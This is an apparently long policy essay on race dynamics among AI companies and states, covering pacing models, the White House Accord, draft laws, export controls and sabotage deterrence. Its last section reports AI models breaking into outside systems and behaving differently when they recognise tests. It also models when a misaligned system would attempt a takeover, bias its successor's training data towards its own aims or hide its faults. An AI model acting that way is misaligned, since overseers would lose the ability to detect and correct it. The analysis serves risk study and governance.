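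In the model, evaluators help by shortening the time it takes to detect a racer, but only if rivals learn what the evaluators find about internal capabilities. Amodei asked evaluators to check safety practices, report incidents and assess alignment, which yields a different kind of information. Companies are also reluctant to publish details that might help competitors, as Anthropic's cuts to METR's assessment showed. A summary figure could avoid this problem. For example, a rival could respond to METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace without learning how Anthropic achieved it.

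OpenAI has proposed perplexity as a measure that companies could publish themselves. It measures how well a model predicts the next word of a text, with lower numbers meaning better prediction. OpenAI considers it the best approximation it has to a model's IQ and has promised to publish its own figures. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that the numbers are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. It also reports that outsiders can't check the figures, because OpenAI produces them with its internal code. A company that wanted to race in secret could report an old model's score. The measure would work much better if embedded evaluators ran the same test on each company's newest models.

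OpenAI's proposal comes close to the pacing pattern in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Companies would agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and raise them as safety methods and human abilities improve. To cross a threshold, a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit would be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. The last two matter most because they determine how quickly companies would detect a breach and how they would respond.

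The July letter "Pacing the Frontier" had already asked for better means of checking, and it urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI. By September, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had signed it, according to Fudenberg and Koh. In June, Anthropic had called for the world to have the option of a coordinated slowdown. Its conditions were that the leading companies take part and can credibly show that they have slowed, Stokel-Walker reports.

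Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Stokel-Walker that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown and that Elon Musk would never agree to one. Musk endorsed Amodei's call in September, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold new capabilities back from the public. Withholding new AI systems would protect the public from their misuse, but the model suggests that it would be a poor way to stop a race, because rivals would have to wait longer to see what a company has built. The same is true of Anthropic's decision to delay new releases until it is better at detecting misuse, which Freedom Bunker lists among the company's voluntary steps. Such a delay needs to be combined with inspections inside the company.

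The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September is the only commitment on safety that the heads of all the main American developers have signed together. It was open to the same objection. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- The company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, and makes sure that they don't hack other systems.
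- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator does the same.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

The Accord adds an outside auditor, but its reports go to each company's own board, and the Accord doesn't require anyone to send them to rivals or the government. So an auditor could know that a company was racing without its competitors finding out.

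The Accord sets no limit on speed, has no legal force and creates no penalties. Business Standard notes that it names no common auditor and no single method of testing. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. President Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and has rejected a slowdown, saying that whoever wins AI wins. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei signed the Accord but told reporters that it was only "a start".

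Better controls could make a race more likely. Suppose they halve the hazard in the example, from 0.9 to 0.45. That is below the lower cutoff, so pacing is no longer an equilibrium. If the firms were already racing, the chance of a disaster within one unit of time falls from 59% to 36%. But if they were pacing, they start to race, and the chance rises from 0 to 36%. Controls that let safety itself advance faster would have a different effect, because they favour pacing. In 2026 the companies seem closer to racing than to pacing, so the Accord has probably reduced the danger, if they carry it out.

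### What it costs to slow down

Amodei has long argued that market forces can reward caution as well as speed. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described how this works in hiring. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". In the model's terms, this race changes the payoffs, because a company that slows down loses some sales but gains staff and perhaps customers.

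This is one executive's account of his own company, and he admits that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. The mechanism is still credible for practices that require little sacrifice, such as publishing a safety test. A delay of several months is a much larger sacrifice, and a recruit who cares about safety would need to be very valuable to make up for it.

The effect also depends on Anthropic's reputation, which critics dispute. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the non-profit Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the statement says that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and its organisers also cite the broken pause commitments. Its signers include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The Center counted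 more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, according to its newsletter (*AISN #86*). If such criticism drives away staff or customers, Anthropic gains less from racing. The criticism can also weaken the race to the top, since a company gains little from caution if people who care about safety condemn it whatever it does.

Anthropic's prospectus warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Basu reports, but investors did not seem put off. The share sale raised $81.3 billion, the most on record, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). In the model, public ownership matters if it makes a company less patient. Altman said that OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could make confident decisions about safety, which suggests that he expects shareholders to make such decisions harder. Anthropic's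 six-week delay so soon after a sale of this size is some evidence against that fear, though Anthropic decided on the delay while it was still private.

Competitors that slow down together also risk lawsuits under American antitrust law. In September, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks. Altman said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

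The subscribers' suspicion makes sense in the model, because pacing between rivals works the same way as the petrol stations' high prices. Each firm holds back because it expects the other to retaliate if it doesn't. At a hazard of 0.9, both firms make more money than they would by racing. Their customers wait longer for better products but, unlike the petrol stations' customers, they also avoid a disaster.

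American antitrust law mainly targets agreements, and a company that merely matches a rival's conduct on its own initiative generally doesn't break it. The model's firms need no agreement, because each can watch the other. But they do need to see each other's progress, and exchanging information about unreleased products worries antitrust lawyers. Even a failed lawsuit can therefore make pacing harder, by discouraging companies from sharing this information. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) found that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators. Guidance that allowed companies to report capabilities to an independent body would solve much of the problem.

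### Speed limits in law

A law doesn't need the companies to trust one another. UA.News reports Amodei's view that only legislation can secure compliance across the industry. His November essay proposes five principles for a law covering companies at or near the frontier:

- Companies would have to assess risks before they begin training a new frontier model and before they use it internally, as well as before they release it. They would also publish serious incidents.
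- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test and audit models, and the authorities could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Independent evaluators would have access similar to that of employees.
- A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and the responsible agency could extend the wait.
- The authorities could stop training or deployment if a model's safety and security did not match its level of capability.

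Anthropic is already trying a 14-day version of the wait, which exempts safety and security research. Mynavi News reports that Amodei regards it as a first step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement.

Requiring companies to wait before using their latest model for AI research would slow them little at first, and more as each new model sped up research more. Suppose a company needs 180 days to develop a model with the help of its latest one, which makes research 1.2 times as fast as its predecessor did. If the company has to use the predecessor for the first 75 days, it falls about 12 days behind schedule. If the latest model makes research three times as fast, a 75-day wait delays the company by 50 days, and a 14-day wait delays it by about nine. If AI could eventually produce a successor in a week, a 75-day wait would make up nearly the whole cycle, so it would set a minimum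 time between generations.

In the model, a speed limit could work without slowing companies to the speed of safety. If the law caps speed at *s* instead of 1, the cutoffs become (*s* − *g*)(α − β) and (*s* − *g*)α. With a cap of 0.75 and the other numbers unchanged, they fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.25 and 0.5. At a hazard of 0.9, the firms could either race or pace without the cap, but with it, only pacing is an equilibrium, because a racer would no longer gain enough to justify the danger. At a hazard of 0.3, the firms could only race without the cap, and the cap makes pacing possible.

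The cap works only if it applies to research inside companies, where it is hardest to enforce. A company might also argue that its new model isn't capable enough to trigger the wait, or train several models at once so that one is always available. Embedded evaluators would have to judge what counts as a much more capable model, which is difficult even for the company's own employees.

Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They would affect the race in different ways:

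- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so its main effect would come through evaluations and the threat of a block.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. That reduces the profit from racing to a release, but a company could still use an unapproved model for its own research unless the regulator blocked that too.
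- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies, which shortens the time it takes to detect a racer. It would also make developers liable to third parties for their models' unintended actions, which raises the cost of an accident. And it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

The SAFE AI Act therefore affects monitoring, payoffs and speed. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, a long time at the present pace of progress. Legislation had largely stalled under the Republicans, but *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats will take control of both houses in January and that their leaders want to pass a bill. They would still face a president who has dismissed calls for regulation.

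### Whether slowing down protects the leaders

Critics suspect that the leading companies want rules that keep competitors out. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video start-up Argil, argued that regulating companies that can afford many lawyers lets them write the rules and shut others out. He also objected, as Freedom Bunker reports, that Amodei's plan would let officials switch off AI projects but includes nothing to keep the regulator honest. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

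Compliance costs make this charge plausible. If audits, secure computing clusters and embedded evaluators cost every company $50 million a year, that would be trivial for a company with $50 billion in revenue and ruinous for one with $20 million. Applying the rules only near the frontier, as Amodei proposes, would protect small start-ups but still burden a company trying to become the next Anthropic just as it starts to threaten the leaders.

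The charge is weaker against a speed limit, because in the pacing pattern the leader slows down and gives up its lead while the follower races to catch up. Freedom Bunker itself notes that Amodei thinks the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a wait of 60 to 90 days would use up much of any lead. Such a rule would suit a company in second place better than the one in first. One commenter quoted there accused Anthropic of seeking this advantage, claiming that it had missed its schedule and now wanted the law to make its competitors wait. But Anthropic's strongest public model led the field in November, so the accusation that it needed help to catch up doesn't fit well.

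Fudenberg and Koh's model has only two firms, so it can't show what happens to newcomers. In the model, at a hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.40 to each firm and racing 0.34, so a company that cared only about money would also support a slowdown if its rivals joined in. Critics who point out that Anthropic would benefit from a slowdown are probably right, but that doesn't prove bad faith, because voluntary pacing could last only if the companies that practised it benefited.

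The accusation that Anthropic presented an ordinary delay as restraint is easier to investigate. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic's prospectus disclosed before the essay appeared that the company was postponing training by more than a month to protect its model from theft. This partly fits Amodei's account, which gives security as one of the reasons. An evaluator inside the company could compare the original schedule with the work Anthropic did in the meantime and report whether the model would have been ready to train in November.

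## Why states race and when restraint would serve them

If Congress limited the pace of AI development, it would slow American companies but wouldn't bind Chinese ones. Many people in Washington think this rules out a slowdown, because they expect the first country with sufficiently advanced AI to dominate the rest.

### The case for getting there first

The best-known version of the argument is *Situational Awareness*, in which Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that superintelligence would bring "a decisive economic and military advantage". Superintelligence here means AI vastly better than people at nearly every intellectual task. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, call this view the dominance doctrine. Its steps are roughly these:

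1. AI systems learn to do most of the work of AI research.
2. Progress then depends on the best available AI and no longer on human researchers, so whoever has the best AI improves fastest. A lead of a few months becomes one that nobody can close.
3. The leader puts its systems to work on weapons, such as drone swarms, missile defences and cyberattacks that stop an enemy from retaliating.
4. The leader can then disarm its rivals cheaply, shut down their AI programmes and keep its position for good.

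Step 2 is doubtful, because followers can copy or steal much of what a leader discovers. But a government may act on the argument without being sure it is right.

Supporters can conclude that their own country should hurry only if they also believe that it matters greatly who wins and that a rival is racing or soon will be. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes the usual fear as an authoritarian state using its lead to end free elections and entrench its rule over the world. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build artificial general intelligence, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 2025 calls it imperative that the United States and its allies win. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the Marine Corps University, calls for the "Free World" to win the race and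 also to avert the dangers that would remain for the winner.

Aschenbrenner acknowledges some of those dangers. He considers controlling systems much smarter than people an unsolved problem and warns that things could easily go wrong during a rapid intelligence explosion. He also had money at stake, since he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund built on his thesis, as the national security publication Lawfare noted.

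A state that holds this view has a particular reason to want AI to do AI research, because faster AI research could speed up the design of every later weapon, while a better missile helps with one kind of war. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a scenario in which 10,000 copies of an AI do world-class research at 100 times human speed. If these copies made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. A three-month lead would then equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

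Hendrycks and colleagues think that a state trying to build self-improving AI at full speed with today's safeguards would probably lose control of the process. They still expect states to be tempted, because officials who consider defeat unacceptable might accept a risk of disaster above 10% to avoid it.

### Dangers that follow from the same premises

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states know this. They find that three dangers would also follow.

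One risk of racing is war. If the United States were close to a system that could neutralise China's nuclear forces, China might prefer a limited attack on data centres or chip factories to waiting. American statements add to this fear. Amodei, who now calls for a slower pace, wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". An American project could avoid provoking an attack if China hadn't noticed the importance of superintelligence, but then there would be no race to win. The project could try to stay secret, but its buildings and electricity use would be hard to hide. China might also hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody had time to spare for safety. Spies make the problem worse, because if they can steal the American systems, the United States loses its lead, and if they can't, China has more reason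 to attack.

Katzke and Futerman also expect loss of control to be more likely if the assumption of a decisive advantage is correct. If AI improved gradually, rivals would keep up or intervene, so a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden jump, perhaps through AI doing AI research. A sudden jump would leave less time to develop methods of control, and losing control of a system able to defeat the world's armies would be especially dangerous.

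The remaining danger is that a country racing to protect its democracy might lose it. The company, project leader or security agency in charge of such a system would have the same advantage over its own country as over foreign ones, which would make a coup much easier. A race also requires speed and secrecy, so the public would have little say in who got this power.

Someone who favours racing can accept all of this and still think that losing is worse. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it races and a 20% chance that China builds one if it holds back, and it considers the two outcomes equally bad. A government that cares most about national survival would race. But if an agreement with inspections brought the 20% below 10%, a government with the same priorities would do better to hold back.

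For this reason they regard the race as a trust dilemma, which has the same structure as Conitzer's house of candles. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival 0. With these numbers, a state does better to hold back if it thinks the other has more than a one in nine chance of doing the same. Even quite poor inspections could then be good enough. If joint restraint were worth only 3, the state would need to be more than 50% confident that the other would hold back.

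### Doubts about the prize and the rival

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question the premises of the argument for racing. They start from a prisoner's dilemma in which each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a lone racer gets 4 and its rival 0. They lower the value of a joint race to 1 because of its dangers, and the value of racing alone to 3 because a decisive advantage is less likely than advocates of racing think. A state then gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back. The numbers only rank the outcomes, and the result depends on how much the doubts lower the value of racing alone. If it were still worth 3.5, the prisoner's dilemma would remain.

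Like Wu, they doubt that a small lead would be decisive. If AI improves through many small steps, a state might need to be perhaps 15 steps ahead to dominate, and rivals could steal the leading system before then. On a security scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means stopping the best-funded state attackers, observers generally put AI companies at 2 or 3. An intelligence explosion might still open a huge gap, but only a state that kept control of its systems would benefit.

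Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think no state faces an opponent that is certain to race whatever happens, because each state's own conduct influences its opponent. They don't say whether a state that did face such an opponent should race. A government that announces a race for dominance gives its rival a reason to start racing. This is a good argument against announcing a race, but it is weaker once both sides have started.

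### Sabotage as a deterrent

If a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival, the state has a reason to sabotage the project first. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang propose using that threat to keep the peace. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. Under their proposal, no great power would bid for dominance, because its rivals would respond with sabotage, from hacking that quietly spoils a training run to missile strikes on data centres.

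They think the great powers are already in this position. A Manhattan Project for superintelligence would be hard to hide, because satellites could see its desert site and many of its top researchers would be Chinese nationals. To keep the threat from starting a war, they want states to make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and give one another some view of what happens inside them.

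Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the argument into three claims in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* and estimates how likely each is if the ones before it are true. "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (70%).
- China then carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60%).
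- The United States backs down instead of risking a world war (60%).

Together these give about a 25% chance that the threat works as intended. The same figures imply a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States doesn't back down, so deterrence would fail dangerously about twice for every three times it succeeded. The estimates are one person's judgement, and Delaney points out that they affect one another, because China is less likely to attack if it expects fierce retaliation.

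In practice, nobody knows what should trigger an attack. Recursive self-improvement is the obvious candidate, but companies are moving towards it gradually, and a state could expand its training runs a little at a time. Delaney replies that vague threats can also deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its jets, but it would probably fly more aggressively if it knew that none ever would.

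Barnett and Scher (2025) note in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that the scheme also requires AI projects to be secure enough to keep out terrorists but open enough for other states to watch and sabotage them. This openness conflicts with Aschenbrenner's advice to lock down the laboratories. If defences against hacking became very good, states might be able to threaten each other's projects only with missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that better algorithms and chips will in time reduce the need for huge data centres, which are the easiest targets. Sabotage therefore seems more likely to delay a race than to prevent one permanently.

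Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rate the risk of war as high under both mutual sabotage and an American national project. They rate the risk of losing control as medium under sabotage and high under the national project. They rate both risks as low under an internationally agreed halt, which their institute favours.

### When both states would keep a moratorium

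In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. Critics replied that every state would have a reason to cheat. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) works out when that would be the case. Two of its authors are affiliated with the institute and so have a stake in the answer, but readers can check the mathematics.

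In their model, each of two states either races, with a 15% risk of losing control of the system if it wins, or pauses, which removes that risk but slows it down. If both make the same choice, the state that is ahead wins with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is its lead, σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, and *e* is about 2.718. Equal rivals have a Δ of 0, so each wins half the time. A state that races while the other pauses gets a boost *B*, equal to its 15% risk divided by σ. Its chance becomes

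*P* / (*P* + (1 − *P*) × *e*^(−*B*)).

If σ is 0.15, *B* is 1, and racing alone raises an equal rival's chance from 50% to 73%.

Suppose the winner takes everything. A safe victory is worth 1 and a rival's safe victory 0, while losing control is worth −*C* to both states, whoever caused it. A lone racer's expected payoff is then 0.73 × (0.85 − 0.15 × *C*), compared with 0.5 if both pause. The table gives each state's expected payoff for three values of *C*.

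| *C* | Both pause | Races while rival pauses | Pauses while rival races | Both race | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.35 | Racing only |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.13 | Racing or pausing |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.07 | −0.28 | −0.33 | Pausing only |

Both states would rather pause together than race together, even when *C* is 0, because a joint race adds danger without changing either side's odds. But when *C* is below about 1.1, each would break a moratorium to get ahead, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Between 1.1 and 3.9, each keeps the moratorium if it trusts the other to do so. Above 3.9, each does better to pause whatever its rival does.

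Since a rival's victory counts as 0, *C* measures how much worse leaders think losing control of AI would be than living under the rival's domination. A leader who sees no difference puts *C* at 0 and races, as in Katzke and Futerman's example. A leader who thinks domination is bad but extinction is far worse may have a *C* well above 3.9. Much of the dispute between those who favour racing and those who favour a moratorium is about this comparison.

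A moratorium is also easier to keep if the loser shares some of the benefits. If a rival's safe victory is worth 0.3, the limits fall from 1.1 and 3.9 to about 0.5 and 2.4. Greater uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence helps too, because a sprint is then less likely to decide the race. Doubling σ lowers the limits to 0.3 and 0.8. The events of 2026 may have made a moratorium both easier and harder to keep. Break-ins by AI systems give leaders a reason to raise *C*, but rapid progress in automated research makes superintelligence look more achievable.

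A moratorium is harder to sustain when one state is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 73% of the time if both states made the same choice. At a *C* of 1.8, the leader is better off pausing whatever its rival does, but the follower races because doing so raises its chance of winning from 27% to 50%. The follower would keep a moratorium only if *C* were at least 2.1.

In the model, a pause is a careful route to superintelligence, and one of the two states still gets there. A moratorium lasting decades would be worth less to leaders who want the technology soon. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments have been growing more worried, citing opinion polls, Britain's 2023 AI safety summit and President Biden's executive order that year. But President Trump revoked the order in 2025, so public concern is a poor guide to the value of *C* that governments act on.

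### The suicide region

A worse disaster makes restraint easier in that model. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion for two states that are both ready to deploy.

Suppose deploying first lowers a state's payoff by 1 and has a 50% chance of being safe. If it is safe, that state gets the whole value of the technology, *V*. If it isn't, each state loses 10. The state that deploys first can expect 0.5 × *V* − 5 − 1, and its rival can expect −5. If neither deploys, both get 0.

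Going first is better for a state than going second when *V* is above 2, but it is better than neither state deploying only when *V* is above 12. Tan calls the range in between the suicide region. At a *V* of 8, the state that goes first expects a payoff of −2 and its rival −5, so each would rather be first, although both would be better off if neither deployed. A planner who counted the harm to both states would wait until *V* reached 22.

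The size of the disaster doesn't affect the choice between going first and second, because both states suffer it either way. If the harm were 100 instead of 10, going first would still be better than going second once *V* reached 2, but deploying would be worthwhile only above 102. Greater harm therefore widens the suicide region. Tan concludes that a limited disaster would not slow the race by itself, and contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that doesn't strike can expect to survive.

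This result assumes that the rival will deploy if the state doesn't. If *V* stayed at 8 and each state trusted the other to wait, neither would deploy, since −2 is worse than 0. But suppose *V* is rising and each expects the other to deploy when it reaches 12. Each then does better to deploy at 11, with an expected payoff of −0.5, than to deploy second and get −5. Both can foresee this, so each wants to deploy at 10, then at 9, and so on down to 2. To prevent this, a promise to wait would have to hold even after deployment became profitable.

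Distrust of the other side's safety standards makes the problem worse. If each state believes its own system has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's only 40%, going first seems to each to prevent some of the danger. With the same numbers, each would rather go first whenever *V* is above 0, instead of only when it is above 2. The argument that the more responsible power must win carries this risk, because both sides can believe it.

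Tan proposes two remedies. First, a state could be required to post collateral before it deploys, which it would lose if it went ahead without an independent safety certificate. In the example, the collateral would have to be 20, twice the harm to one state, to match the state's choice to the planner's. Tan admits that nobody could post collateral on the scale of a global catastrophe, though smaller sums would still help. Second, the states could agree to share the prize. If the second state were guaranteed about 45% of the value, neither would hurry until *V* reached 22.

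Sharing is more realistic than collateral, but it depends on the winner keeping its word when nobody can force it to. Delaney discusses a similar problem with American promises to leave China's government alone. One possible solution is to train the AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any successor without that safeguard. The United States might not want to accept such a strict limit, and China would have to check that the training had worked.

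### Export controls, China and the Manchester Compact

American policy in late 2026 supports speed at home while trying to slow China. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence sets no limit on pace, so it offers China no restraint to match. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips in foreign data centres without importing them. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) cites unnamed sources saying that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses that access entirely.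 In early December, Congress was considering stricter chip controls in its annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun.

If the rule works, it lengthens the American lead, which gives American companies more time for safety work if they choose to use it. But in Roussel and colleagues' model, a longer lead makes the leader more willing to pause and the follower less willing. A longer lead may also make sabotage more attractive to China, which has less reason to attack if it expects to catch up. However, enforcing the rule requires finding out who is using which chips, and governments would need the same information to check compliance with a moratorium.

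China's intentions are harder to establish. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, which found that neither China's public statements nor the available evidence on its investments showed a race to artificial general intelligence. Delaney thinks influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. Yet Roussel and colleagues report that in 2025 the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan to reach superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment. Although this is a company's plan, American officials who already expect a race are likely to treat it as the Chinese government's.

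Britain has made the most prominent recent proposal for an international agreement. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the Prime Minister's Office says that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Business Quarter reports that Burnham wants international principles before a British AI law.

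The United States and China both belong to the G20. Disclosure and independent checks could give states the confidence they need in a trust dilemma, but the principles announced so far set no limit on speed. Inspections can also expose military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think this is partly why arms control is rare, but they expect the problem to be manageable for superintelligence, because a project to build it would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see, and would be separate from ordinary civilian AI.

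Companies now use AI to do AI research in data centres that may also serve customers, and satellite images don't show which work a data centre is doing. To check whether companies comply with a limit on automated research, foreign inspectors would probably need access to the companies' records, which contain the methods a rival would most like to copy.

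## What happens when a racing developer relies on a misaligned system

A company or state that wants to get ahead has a reason to give its best AI system as much of the research as possible. If that system is misaligned, the developer's hurry gives the system more influence but less time to use that influence.

### How human and AI incentives feed each other

Finding misalignment takes time. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its models' work for break-ins to outside systems and in July 2026 disclosed three incidents. In August it came across a fourth, from January, that the search had missed. By then the company had several newer models. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. A developer that hurries from one version to the next could have a faulty model helping to build its successor before anyone checks the records.

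Alignment tests also become outdated. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, surroundings that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Its behaviour in real use isn't always worse. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. But developers still have to keep rebuilding their tests, and a fast schedule leaves less time for that.

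An AI system that does AI research also shapes the system that comes after it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, had Claude write conversations in which a user asks for advice on an ethical dilemma. Claude then rewrote the answers to fit Anthropic's constitution, a statement of how Claude should act and why. Models trained on the rewritten answers misbehaved in about 1% of tests, while models trained without the rewriting step misbehaved in 19%. Claude's influence was good in this case, but a misaligned model in the same role could bias the answers towards its own aims, and a person checking thousands of conversations might not notice a slight bias. It could also influence its successor just by choosing what the successor reads. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models with identical alignment training can adopt different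 values if they have read different documents beforehand.

When a developer trains new versions often, a misaligned system has limited time to act before it is replaced. The three unreleased models behind Anthropic's recent speed-up finished training only a month or two apart, according to The Indian Express. By Shulman's rule, a system that expects to lose its position has less to lose by taking a risk.

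However, a system that can influence its successor has less reason to act before it is replaced. Suppose a system values taking control at 100, a failed attempt at 0, and replacement by a successor with unrelated aims at 5. It would attempt to take control if its chance of success were above 5%. Now suppose it has a 50% chance of giving the successor its own aims, and values such a successor at 60. Waiting is then worth 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 5 = 32.5, so it would make the attempt only if its chance of success were above 32.5%. Such a system is less likely to rebel openly and harder to catch. Its developer sees no incidents, concludes that its precautions are more than good enough, and speeds up.

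A misaligned system also benefits when its developer stays ahead, because a rival company's AI probably doesn't share its aims either. So it has a reason to do excellent research until it has a chance to act on its own aims.

Human checks take up a larger share of development time as AI gets faster at the rest of the work. Suppose a new version takes 90 days of AI work and 10 days of human checks. Skipping the checks shortens the schedule by a tenth. Once AI can do the same work in 10 days, skipping them cuts the schedule in half. Competition already gives developers a reason to skimp on safety, and this growing time saving makes skipping checks most tempting when the system being checked is most capable.

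### Passing aims from one generation to the next

Small errors add up for developers just as they do for an AI that improves itself in small steps. If each new generation has a 99% chance of keeping its developers' intended aims, independently of the others, those aims have about a 90% chance of surviving ten generations. At 95% per generation, the chance is about 60%.

Racing can make the intended aims less likely to survive, because hasty testing may lower the chance that each generation keeps them, and faster development fits more generations into a year. The table uses invented rates to show the chance that the aims survive two years.

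| Pace | 99% per generation | 95% per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 generations a year (8 in all) | 92% | 66% |
| 12 generations a year (24 in all) | 79% | 29% |

A developer that makes 12 generations a year is as safe as one that makes four only if its chance of failure in each generation is about a third as high.

This arithmetic leaves out the chance that developers correct a misaligned system. Suppose that aims go wrong in 5% of new generations, and that when a generation is misaligned, its developers have a 50% chance of noticing the fault and repairing it in the next one. The chance that a given generation has the intended aims then settles at 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%. If developers have only a 5% chance of making the repair, that figure gradually falls to 50%. Having time to find and fix faults may therefore matter as much as getting each generation right.

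Some evidence suggests that developers are correcting misaligned behaviour in newer models. When Anthropic recreated the situation behind one of its incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. OpenAI reported that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. Transformer called the evidence for Astra's alignment questionable, because the model is remarkably aware of being tested and behaved as worryingly as earlier models in a British government test. Developers can only repair faults they detect, and a system that aimed to preserve its goals would try to hide those faults.

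Failures are also unlikely to be independent. If they all come from one flaw in the training method, either every generation is misaligned or none is. A 95% chance of avoiding the flaw would then give a 95% chance of surviving ten generations, instead of the 60% expected if failures were independent. But developers who missed the flaw once would probably miss it again, especially if copies of the same AI do the checking.

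A system's aims may also shift gradually. Ten equal steps in unrelated directions leave a system about three steps from where it began, while ten steps in the same direction leave it ten steps away. If developers apply the same training pressure in every generation, the shifts will tend to add up. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a system learns from scores.

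### What present systems show

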